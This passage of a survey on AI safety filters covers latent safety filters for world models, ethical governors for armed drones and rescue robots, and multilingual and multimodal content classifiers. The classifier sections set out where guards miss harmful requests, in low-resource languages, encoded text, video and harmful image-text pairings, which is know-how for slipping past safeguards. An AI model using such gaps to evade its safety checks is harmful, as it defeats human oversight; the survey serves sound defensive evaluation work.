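*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* makes such a comparison in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped corridor to a goal, and each episode places one block at random in the corridor. The encoders receive two consecutive camera images along with the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the block. The filter checks each action, a sequence of five pushes, and brakes the ball if it rejects the action. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block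 during the pushes or the braking that follows.

The study compared three designs that differ in how they use the safety labels. The first trains a classifier on the planner's code, which the world model learned without safety labels. The second adds the labels to the world model's training, so that the planner and the filter could share one code. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. All the tests used the same planner. The researchers set each filter's threshold from held-out data so that it would accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions.

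They also rendered 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, goal and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is unsafe in one scene and safe in the other.

| | Planner's code | Jointly trained code | Separate safety code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
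| Unsafe actions accepted, block hazards only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs decided correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached with the filter | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's code contained practically nothing about the block. Its filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The sensor images did contain information about the block, because the separate encoder received the same images and preserved that information in a code of only 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the planner's. The world model's training included the action-reconstruction term of Toso and colleagues, but this term did not preserve information about the block, possibly because the ball's pushes cannot move it.

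All three filters met the overall 2 percent target for unsafe actions, but the filter on the planner's code accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that were due to the block. Most hazards in the data involved walls, which stay in the same place, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict them. A filter that does well on wall hazards can therefore meet the overall target even if it misses a rarer kind of hazard much more often.

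Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all episodes ended in a contact. The filter on the separate safety code cut contacts to about 7 percent without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters allowed even fewer contacts, but mainly because they stopped the ball in most episodes.

Missing information is not the only cause of the false alarms in the table. When the researchers gave the same small classifier the full state, including the block's exact position, it refused 26 percent of safe actions, more than it did with the separate safety code. A classifier also needs the information in a form it can easily use. The scene pairs are therefore better evidence of what each code contains than the false alarm rates are.

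These results come from one maze and one world model. The researchers also calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2 percent target does not carry over to the actions a planner proposes.

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of encoders on three simulated tasks, comparing filters whose encoders stayed fixed with filters whose encoders kept learning during safety training. The further training reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. But on a task where a car drives to a goal among hazards, it also lowered the success rate for five of the six encoders, in one case from 86 to 32 percent. An encoder trained for safety can therefore still produce an overcautious filter.

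### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

A better encoder cannot help if the sensor never recorded the relevant fact. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this problem with a real robot arm and distinguishes two forms of it. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is violating a safety constraint now. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations do not show that it is coming.

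One experiment on an estimation gap used a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72°C, and an ordinary colour camera shows melting but not temperature. The planner left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. A filter trained with both colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter with only colour images failed to prevent overheating in 85 percent of trials.

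To measure the prediction gap, the researchers had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could record spilled grains but not the bottle's contents. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the planner acted without interference while a world model predicted the outcome of each short sequence of actions. The camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20 percent to more than half of the sequences that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

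Kim and colleagues propose a separate test for each gap. The test for estimation gaps uses mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after it. The ratio I(Y; X) / H(Y) ranges from 0, when the observation gives no information about the label, to 1, when it determines the label. The researchers estimate this ratio by training a simple classifier on the encoded observations. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more information.

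For the wax, the colour camera scored 0.22 and the infrared camera scored 0.80. Plain accuracy would have made the colour camera look much better, because its classifier was right 87 percent of the time. Its accuracy was only 63 percent when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, and guessing would achieve 50 percent.

The colour camera scored 0.96 for the rice because spilled rice is easy to see, so this test cannot detect a prediction gap. The second test compares the world model's predictions 16 steps ahead with what happened. Overall, the models with and without touch were almost equally accurate. But when they disagreed about whether the outcome would be safe, the model with touch was right about three quarters of the time. The cases that depend on the hidden fact may be a small share of the data, as with the block in the maze.

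A simulation by the same researchers shows that a filter can learn an unsafe fallback if it learns only from visible failures. A vehicle heats up while inside a hot region, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. With infrared images, the filter learned a fallback that drove the vehicle out before it overheated. With only colour images, it learned one that stopped the vehicle inside the hot region, where the vehicle overheated without any damage appearing in the images.

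The obvious remedy is to add the missing sensor, but Kim and colleagues also tested robots that have only a colour camera during use. For the wax, they trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its mutual-information score was still only 0.15, because the colour images contained no more information than before. The filter had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it could not estimate how hot the wax was. It therefore lifted the pan earlier than the infrared filter did, and at more variable temperatures.

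For the rice, they kept the world model and used 50 recorded spills to tighten each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 12 percent of spill-causing sequences. The camera-only filter then refused any sequence with a predicted spill probability of 2 percent or more, while the filter with touch refused only those at 24 percent or more. With a full bottle, both filters allowed a spill in 14 percent of trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 60 percent of trials and the camera-only filter in 18 percent. Calibration removed the excess misses but caused more false alarms.

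### When a guarantee about codes holds for the real system

Some information can be lost without harm. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two vehicles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The full state has six numbers, which give the position and heading of each vehicle. The code keeps only three, the relative position of the vehicles and the heading of the one under control. It discards their absolute position, which does not affect the distance between them.

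Lutkus and colleagues give a condition under which a proof about codes also guarantees that the real system is safe. They count a code as safe only if no unsafe state produces it. The filter uses a barrier function φ on the codes and allows φ to fall no faster than αφ, where α is a rate the designers choose. If the model of how codes change has an error of at most γ, and φ changes by at most L per unit of change in the code, the error can make φ fall faster by up to Lγ. In the worst case φ stops falling at −Lγ/α, where the filter requires φ to rise at a rate of Lγ, which offsets the error. The system therefore stays safe if every code with φ at or above that value is safe.

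In the example, the vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart, the error is at most 1, L is 1 and α is 2. The margin is therefore 0.5, and the filter enforces a distance of at least 5. In a simulation with a disturbance that always pushed the vehicles towards each other, the true distance never fell below 4.5.

This margin covers errors in predicting the code. It does not measure how much safety varies among states that have the same code. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, add a second margin for that. They call the set of states with the same code a fiber. Let h(x) be the true safety of state x, which is negative if x is unsafe. Choose one reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect D(z) is the largest amount by which h can drop between the reference state and any other state on the fiber that the system can reach. If φ never overstates the safety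 of the reference state, then

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z).

In one calculation, φ is 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, so the true safety is at least 0.1. To guarantee safety in general, designers have to build both margins into the barrier, Lγ/α for the model error and the largest defect for the fibers. They then have to check that the filter can still enforce the stricter barrier.

No margin is large enough if the defect is infinite. Mootz and colleagues prove that this can happen when the discarded part of the state never influences the code, grows without correction, and can make the system arbitrarily unsafe. Their example is a pole balanced on a cart, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and rate of rotation. These are enough to balance the pole, and the model can predict them without the cart's position. In two simulated runs that differed only in the cart's starting position and speed,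 the codes and control actions were identical throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9. No monitor that uses only codes and actions, including one that looks for unfamiliar codes, could have distinguished the two runs.

If the discarded part dies away by itself, the defect stays finite and a guarantee is possible. If it eventually influences the code, a filter with memory may be able to reconstruct it. Mootz and colleagues obtain a nearly complete rule for linear systems. No guarantee is possible if safety depends on a discarded mode that grows and never shows up in the code. Otherwise, a guarantee can carry over under some conditions on the system. Engineers can check this before they train a controller or a filter.

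The researchers also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with an added requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the code. The model error did not show which encoders were better for safety, and was on average slightly larger for those with the requirement. The estimated fiber defect did show it, with a median of 0.03 with the requirement and 0.80 without. With both margins included, the estimated bound implied safety in some region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement and for none of the 29 others compared. One encoder without the requirement was left out because its cart left the track.

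All 59 remaining encoders kept the cart on the track, so the experiment compares how much one could prove about them, not how safely they behaved. The estimates come from samples and are not proofs. Computing them requires the true state of the system, which is available in a simulation of a cart but rarely for a robot that works from images. Computing the overlap requires only logged actions and whether their outcomes were safe, so engineers can use it where they cannot compute the fiber defect, although it provides no margin for a proof.

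## What an ethical governor must be told about the situation

An ethical governor works from statements that people can read, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where a mission's orders allow attacks), rather than from unreadable lists of numbers like the learned codes in the previous section. This makes its reasoning easy to follow, but someone or something has to supply each statement, and the governor has few ways to check whether it is true.

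*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the best-documented design and tests it on a simulated armed drone. The drone's planner proposes to attack every enemy target it identifies. The governor applies its prohibitions and requirements, and also checks that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty and that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable for a target of that importance.

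### Five inputs and where they come from

The drone's perception system assigns the target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. Whoever prepares the mission sets a minimum certainty for each class, and the governor refuses to engage a target that falls below it. If the perception system labels a farmer a combatant with high certainty, the governor treats him as one in every later step. The design allows intelligence from a military network to correct the label but doesn't specify how. Arkin and colleagues call accurate identification "a major assumption of this research". In a later paper, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) concede that accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

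Software turns map data and other mission information into logical statements about protected sites. In one test scenario, enemy soldiers attend a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The statement that the target is close to a cultural landmark triggers a prohibition, and the governor vetoes the attack. If the cemetery were missing from the map, the software would not produce that statement and the prohibition would not apply. A missing fact has the opposite effect on rules that require an attack, because the governor refuses any attack unless it has evidence that such a rule applies.

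People write the rules of engagement, and someone else translates them into logic. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, note that badly described or badly conveyed rules have already contributed to deaths and violations among human soldiers. As a safeguard, their program shows the operator each of the mission's obligations in plain text and asks for acceptance before the mission. However, the governor evaluates the logical formula, which the design stores separately from the text. If the translator makes a mistake in the formula, the governor can enforce a different rule from the one the operator accepted.

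The governor estimates collateral damage itself. It combines a table of blast radii with the people and buildings its perception system detects nearby, so if the perception system misses someone, the estimate is too low. In a scenario in the 2012 paper, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb after predicting no civilian harm. Ground forces then find that two noncombatants have died, and the robot detects heavy damage to a civilian building. A separate component compares the prediction with the result and adds 57.75 points to a running score, which is enough to disable the bombs. A second attack, with missiles, also causes more civilian casualties than predicted, which raises the score to its maximum of 100 and disables every weapon. The numbers are placeholders, but the scenario shows that this safeguard responds to a wrong estimate only after people have died.

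Military necessity is a whole number from 1 to 5 that comes with the mission and represents the target's importance. At level 1 the governor accepts no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at level 5 a high amount. No sensor measures military necessity, so if a planner sets it too high, the governor cannot detect the mistake from its other inputs.

### Changing one number in a convoy attack

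In another of the 2009 scenarios, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. A rule requires attacks on enemy convoys, and no rule prohibits attacking this one. The governor searches for a point from which to release a 500-pound bomb, and rejects those that would damage the hospital or the apartment building. Every remaining point puts some civilians at risk. The governor chooses one that may kill the people in the taxi. It permits the attack because military necessity is 2, a level that allows low collateral damage.

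If the planner had entered 1 instead of 2, the governor would have had to reject the bomb, even with the convoy, the buildings and the taxi in the same places. Its algorithm would then have tried a less powerful weapon, the Hellfire missile. In the scenario's hypothetical weapon table, the missile harms noncombatants within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, but it is only 20 percent effective against a small convoy, compared with 90 percent for the bomb. The governor would permit the missile if its algorithm found a release point that would neutralise the convoy without endangering the taxi, and would otherwise veto the attack.

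In these scenarios the researchers supplied the facts. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) found this to be common. The case studies they reviewed either used very simple methods of gathering evidence or relied on an "oracle" that provided it in the right form. Such tests can show that a governor draws the right conclusion from true statements, but not that a robot could obtain those statements.

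### Governors that simulate consequences

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a governor that relies less on labels. It simulates each possible action and scores the result. It can veto actions and can also make the robot step in to protect someone.

Every half second, the governor takes the current positions and headings of the robot and everyone nearby and simulates about 30 possible actions, each for 10 seconds into the future. These roughly 300 seconds of simulation fit into half a second because the simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time. In the basic scheme, each outcome gets a danger score for the robot and another for the human: 0 if safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the governor chooses an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it chooses the action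 least dangerous for the human, even if the robot has to risk a collision.

The researchers tested this with small wheeled robots, some of which played the humans. The hole was a virtual square whose location they gave to the robot. An external tracking system supplied the positions. The simulator's map was fixed, so the robot could not have responded to a change in the arena. The simulator also assumed that each "human" would move in a straight line at constant speed. This was not quite true, but the governor corrected for it by starting again from fresh positions every half second.

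With one "human" heading for the hole, the robot diverted it in every run. With two, it saved at least one in 19 of 33 runs (58 percent), including 3 runs (9 percent) in which it saved both. In the other 14 it saved neither. Winfield (2014) reports, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the robot clearly had time to save one. Videos showed it starting towards one "human", turning towards the other and reaching neither in time. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that the robot could change its decision every half second.

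The robot had enough information about the arena to save one "human", but it kept no record of which one it had already set off to save. A rule for choosing between the "humans" might have prevented the failures, but the researchers left it out because they thought ethicists should decide it. Many of the successes were due to chance, because small differences in starting time or position made the danger to one "human" show up first.

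*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) applied the same approach to humanoid robots. Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* describes a later trial in which a "human" has to choose between two buttons without knowing which is correct. If the "human" heads for the wrong one, the robot points to the other. The robot can help because it receives the correct answer at the start. If it received the wrong answer, the same program would direct people away from the correct button.

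Simulation works best for physical harms. Dennis and Fisher point out that it cannot establish whether an action threatens someone's autonomy and is unlikely to be enough for judging privacy within a small group such as a family.

### What a proof about such a robot covers

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the governor so that they could test it with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of another program. They gave the governor four abstract actions and had the checker try every combination of predicted outcomes. They proved that the governor chooses an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts that outcome for every other action too. The proof shows that the governor applies its priorities correctly to the predictions it receives, but not that those predictions are right.

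The researchers also checked the governor in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They proved that if the robot detects that a human is in danger and has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in. But the second human fell in with a probability of 71.9 percent. The governor's priorities were correct, but the robot could not detect any danger until the humans had started to move, and by then its own first move had put the hole between it and the second human.

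Dennis and colleagues list other limits. The governor evaluates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that an action will leave it with only bad options. It also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context.

### Whether a fixed vocabulary can describe people

Context matters most when a governor has to classify people. The laws of war protect soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Arkin's algorithm includes a request for friendly forces to take such a person prisoner, but the governor first needs a statement that the person has surrendered. Raised hands can be a surrender or a signal to someone else, and a man who puts down his rifle may be giving up or clearing a jam. To tell which, an observer often has to know what happened before and what the people present mean by the gesture.

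Critics object that no list of categories written in advance can capture all this. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, argues that it is fundamentally difficult to distinguish military from non-military objectives or to judge whether harm is proportionate, so it is also difficult to derive constraints for either. Designers also have to choose the rules before they know which situations will arise. If two situations differ in a way the vocabulary cannot express, the governor has to treat them alike, just as a filter does with states that share a description.

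The same problem arises with care robots. Dennis and Fisher describe a governor that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, using cues such as raised voices, but a caregiver may raise their voice in anger or because the patient is hard of hearing.

Part of this objection is about perception, which can improve. Arkin and colleagues expect that robots will eventually identify targets better than soldiers can, because robots can process information faster and draw on more sensors. Better identification would help where a fighter and a civilian look or behave differently, but less where the difference is in what someone intends or in events that no sensor recorded.

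### A governor that reads ordinary language

Another response is to replace the fixed list with free text. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm. A small language model reads a description of the task and estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor converts p into a risk score and moves the arm to a safe position if the score reaches a threshold.

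The model learned from short descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. In evaluation, it missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe cases, about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones, about 22 percent. During training, its error on the training examples kept falling while its error on other examples rose, a sign that it was memorising examples instead of learning a general pattern.

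Free text can express distinctions that a fixed list leaves out, but only if someone writes them down. The instruction "Put the cup on the table" is the same whether or not a child's hand is in the way. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut intend their governor to work alongside controllers that sense physical hazards. They acknowledge that its training data may not capture cultural differences or changing human behaviour. They leave testing on real robots and adding cameras and proximity sensors to future work. Ethical governors in general remain experimental, and Winfield wrote in 2025 that there were no real-world ethical robots.

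### Refusing, restricting the setting and asking people

A governor could refuse whenever it is in doubt, as Arkin's does when a target's certainty is too low. This depends on the doubt showing up in its inputs. The 2026 governor is supposed to take doubt into account through its risk score,

R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V,

where U is one minus the probability of the likelier class and V is the variance of the two class probabilities. But the model has only two classes, so U and V both depend on p alone, and a little algebra shows that R always rises with p. A threshold on R is therefore equivalent to some threshold on p. The two extra terms give the governor no separate information about doubt.

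If a cemetery is missing from the map, the governor has no reason to doubt that the area is clear. Designers could instead make the governor refuse unless it receives a positive statement that no protected site is nearby. Someone would then have to vouch for the whole area, and could be wrong. Refusal can also cause harm. A drone usually spares civilians by holding its fire, but the "human" in Winfield's experiment falls into the hole if the robot stands still.

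A governor has to make fewer distinctions if its setting is restricted. Arkin and colleagues require people to confirm the kill zones and the permitted classes of target before a mission. This helps most if the zone contains only military vehicles and nobody else can enter. That is hard to arrange, because a kill zone limits where the drone may attack but not who is there. In their own scenarios, the funeral, the hospital and the taxi are all inside kill zones.

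The remaining option is to leave classification to people. An operator who approves "enemy convoy" as a target class before take-off has not classified the vehicles that the drone will meet. The design leaves that classification to the perception system. An operator who watches the mission can do more, and can cancel an attack immediately without a second person's approval. But if the operator sees only the drone's sensor images, neither the operator nor the drone has any information that those images omit.

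Even a correct classification does not guarantee the right decision. Arkin and colleagues based one scenario on video from an Apache helicopter that fired on three men planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot then received an order to kill the wounded man.

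## Content classifiers across languages, encodings and media

Unlike an ethical governor, a content classifier does not need anyone to supply statements about the situation, because it judges the request or reply directly. But people can express the same request in many languages, scripts and media. A classifier that recognises a dangerous question in English may miss it in Burmese, or flag a harmless question because it is in Hindi.

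### From text to verdict

A classifier typically starts by normalising the text, which means converting variant spellings and characters to a single form. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that uses a typical sequence of steps. The detector replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces. Replacing the look-alikes requires a separate table because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, treats a Latin and a Cyrillic "a" as unrelated.

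A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A neural network converts the tokens into an internal representation, a list of often several thousand numbers. The classifier computes a score from this list and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard model with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, has a separate threshold for each category of harm, so its designers can accept more false alarms where a miss would be worse. Its training inputs were at most 1,200 tokens long. It can cover a longer text by checking overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if it flags any window, but this takes more computing time.

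An unfamiliar form of writing can cause problems at every step. Normalisation leaves a character unchanged if its table doesn't include it. The tokeniser may split a word into fragments that were rare in training. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, measured this splitting for the open language model Qwen2.5-7B. For each word of the English text, a Mandarin translation needed 1.07 tokens, an Amharic one 5.2 and a Telugu one 8.2. The network may then represent the request differently from the same request in English, and a threshold chosen for English scores may not work for the resulting score.

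### Why the guarded model may understand more

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying problem as mismatched generalisation. A language model learns from a large and varied collection of text, but the examples that teach it or its guard to recognise harm are far fewer and mostly in English. A model can therefore learn to read Amharic or an encoded message without learning to recognise danger in it. Guards also tend to be much smaller than the models they protect, because they have to check every request with little compute.

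Since the guarded model can extract the meaning from the same text, the classifier's encoder is what loses it, and a better classifier could in principle help. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a lower limit on the computation that classifier may need. Under cryptographic assumptions, one can construct from an existing language model a new model and a source of disguised harmful prompts that the new model answers as if they were undisguised. If the original model takes time t per token, no filter that runs in much less than t^ε can tell these prompts from ordinary ones, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that any model now in use is one of them.

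### The gap between English and other languages

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, built a benchmark that other researchers now often use. It contains about 29,000 pairs of requests and responses in 17 languages, most of them translations from English. They also compared existing guards on English and multilingual versions of older benchmarks. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful items that the guard flags:

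F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts, OpenAI's moderation service scored 88 percent in English and 74 percent on the multilingual version. MD Judge, an open guard model, fell from 85 to 39 percent.

F1 combines precision and recall, so it does not show which kind of error a guard makes. *SingGuard* (2026) reports the two separately for Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. On the requests in the PolyGuard benchmark, its precision was 96 percent but its recall was only 58 percent, so it missed 42 percent of the harmful requests. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports a more extreme case in ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard from Google, whose F1 was 42 percent in English and 3.1 percent in Burmese. It had no false alarms in Burmese, so its precision there was 100 percent, and the F1 score therefore implies a recall below 2 percent. The guard missed about 98 percent of the harmful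 items.

*HaloGuard 1.0* has the opposite problem. The error rates of its smaller version vary widely by language group:

| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

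The version with five times as many parameters still flagged 61 percent of safe Indic prompts, and it missed more of the harmful ones.

An early version of the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger because its developers had translated only the harmful training examples. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Translating harmless examples too reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the remaining false alarms to the small share of harmful examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian training data, 29 and 30 percent. However, the share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean was even smaller, at 25 percent, and those languages had far fewer false alarms, so the cause is still unclear.

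Some of the errors counted against a classifier in such tests are labelling mistakes in the benchmark. When the HaloGuard developers reviewed 1,420 of their model's failures on English benchmarks, they judged that 77 percent of the apparent misses were harmless prompts wrongly labelled harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Only 3 percent of the apparent false alarms were labelling errors. The developers were judging their own model by their own policy, but other people also disagree about such labels. In a check of the PolyGuard data, with three annotators per item, agreement was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

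Language also affects guards that judge an AI agent's actions. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on 1,220 recorded steps. They translated only the user's request into five languages, leaving the action and its label unchanged. After translation, open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions, by up to 5 percentage points. Some guards below 10 billion parameters missed more attacks, with the largest drop in recall, 7.4 points, in Amharic. The effects on single requests could be larger than these averages. When a request for a Paris hotel recommendation was in Turkish, one guard blocked 92 percent of the steps, compared with 12 percent in English.

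The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed none of its verdicts. But it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so its stability does not measure how well it judges requests in other languages.

### When a new threshold is not enough

If a classifier ranked prompts correctly in every language but gave lower scores in some, a separate threshold for each language would correct for the lower scores. An earlier study by Aziz and colleagues supported this view. It found that a simple classifier trained on a model's English representations could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in other languages as in English.

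Balani and Panda argue that the test was too easy because the harmless prompts looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained the same kind of classifier on English and applied it to nine other languages, first with harmless prompts that were easy to tell from harmful ones, then with harmless prompts worded like harmful requests. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

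On the easy prompts, AUROC was at least 0.97 in every language. On the hard ones, it was 0.99 in French and 0.93 in Hindi, but only 0.79 in both Telugu and Swahili, and 0.56 in Amharic. AUROC is always at least (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate), so a classifier with an AUROC of 0.56 that misses 10 percent of harmful prompts must flag at least 38 percent of harmless ones.

Poor translations do not fully explain the drop. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well on an automatic quality measure, yet AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Performance tended to be worse in languages that need more tokens per word, but it was much better in Hindi than in Amharic, which needs about as many. Nine languages are too few to separate the possible causes.

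### Mixed languages

Many people mix languages within a sentence or write one language in the script of another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, finds that most safety evaluations leave out mixed-language text. Training data can also leave out such writing. The instructions for producing HaloGuard's Hindi examples required Devanagari script and excluded Hindi in Latin letters, which is common online.

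*Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested general language models on text that mixes English with four Indian languages in Latin script, and most scored below 50 percent at detecting harm. *GENDIS* (2026) used real YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, including 3,287 that mix languages. Its classifiers detected comments about gender rather than dangerous requests, but all of them did best in English. Such evidence is valuable because benchmarks of translated English prompts contain few of the spellings, slang and local references that people actually use.

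### Encoded text, images, speech and video

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison across media. It tested 15 models, some of them dedicated guards and others general models instructed to act as guards, on nearly 184,000 samples. On one set of requests that covers all the media, average recall was 86 percent for text, 89 percent for images and 90 percent for speech, but only 42 percent for video.

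Recall on encoded text averaged 41 percent. Four of the dedicated guards flagged none of it, while two large general models flagged at least 99 percent, so models can recognise harm in this form. *TRACE* (2026) also found encoding to be the hardest of the disguises it tested. One guard missed only 9.6 percent of harmful prompts overall, with a false alarm rate of 9.1 percent, but its F1 was only 30 percent when it judged responses to encoded requests.

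A classifier can have high recall without detecting harm. In *Omni-UBench*, one small model flagged 79 percent of the encoded requests, but it also flagged most inputs from which the researchers had removed all content, such as blank images and silent recordings.

The guards flagged 78 percent of requests that put harmful words inside a picture, but only 39 percent of requests in which the picture and the text were harmless separately and dangerous together. They also mistakenly flagged, on average, 46 percent of requests that paired a harmless picture with wording typical of attempts to get around a guard, compared with 17 percent of ordinary questions about images.

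Some guards never receive the relevant information. In the comparison in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), text-only guards received only the text of a request that included an image. A transcript also omits information, namely the speaker's voice and any other sounds. *AudioGuard* (2026) therefore uses one classifier for the transcript and another for the sound. The transcript classifier was right on 94 percent of the speech samples in the project's own benchmark, and training it on transcripts with errors made it more robust.

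### Translating first and normalising text

One remedy is to translate text into English, where classifiers work best. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta and two universities, tested this for detecting toxic language, against classifiers that read the original text. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had not been trained on data similar to the test data. Translation did better in only three of seven languages when the direct classifier had been trained on such data.

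Translation helped most for languages with plenty of online text and good translation systems, so it helps least with the languages for which classifiers have the least data. Language models used as translators may also refuse to translate toxic text. Additional training in translation reduced these refusals but sometimes made detection worse in languages with few resources. Translation can extend coverage to many languages, but some accuracy may be lost. The system in *X-Guard* (2025) detects the language, translates the text and then classifies it. It correctly classified 70 percent of 65,000 test items in 132 languages.

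Normalisation takes far fewer resources and handles unusual characters and spellings. *Baszta* (2026) tested it on a Polish safety classifier with 520 prompts and six kinds of altered spelling. The alterations changed 8.7 percent of the classifier's predictions without normalisation and 3.0 percent with it. The researchers generated the alterations themselves, so the result does not show how well the defence would work against someone who adapts to it.

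*DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalising text during use helped, but normalising the training data removed the altered examples the model could have learned from. A multilingual guard's normalisation rules also have to depend on the language, because stripping accents merges different words in Vietnamese, and replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones garbles ordinary Russian.

### Training on more languages

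Kumar and colleagues trained their own guards on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. The best reached an F1 of 87 percent on requests in their benchmark, compared with 68 percent for Llama Guard 3. Their guards probably had an advantage because much of the training data came from the same English collection as the benchmark, though from a separate part of it.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which judges responses, started from a guard trained on the PolyGuard data and added training examples aimed at its errors. On the benchmark's 29,053 responses, misses fell from 1,531 to 360 and false alarms from 1,999 to 1,482. But the developers had used failures on this benchmark to decide which examples to generate, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

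Training can carry over to related languages. *CREST* (2025) outperformed other guards in French, Italian and Portuguese without any training examples in those languages. For languages further from English, local data can nearly close the performance gap with English. The largest SEA-Guard model had an F1 of 80 percent in English and 78 percent in Burmese, but it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless items in both languages.

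### Judging the response as well as the request

A guard can also check the model's response, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. This gives it a second chance to detect harm, which may be explicit in the response even if it was only implicit in the request. The additional check either delays the response or has to run while the model is writing it.

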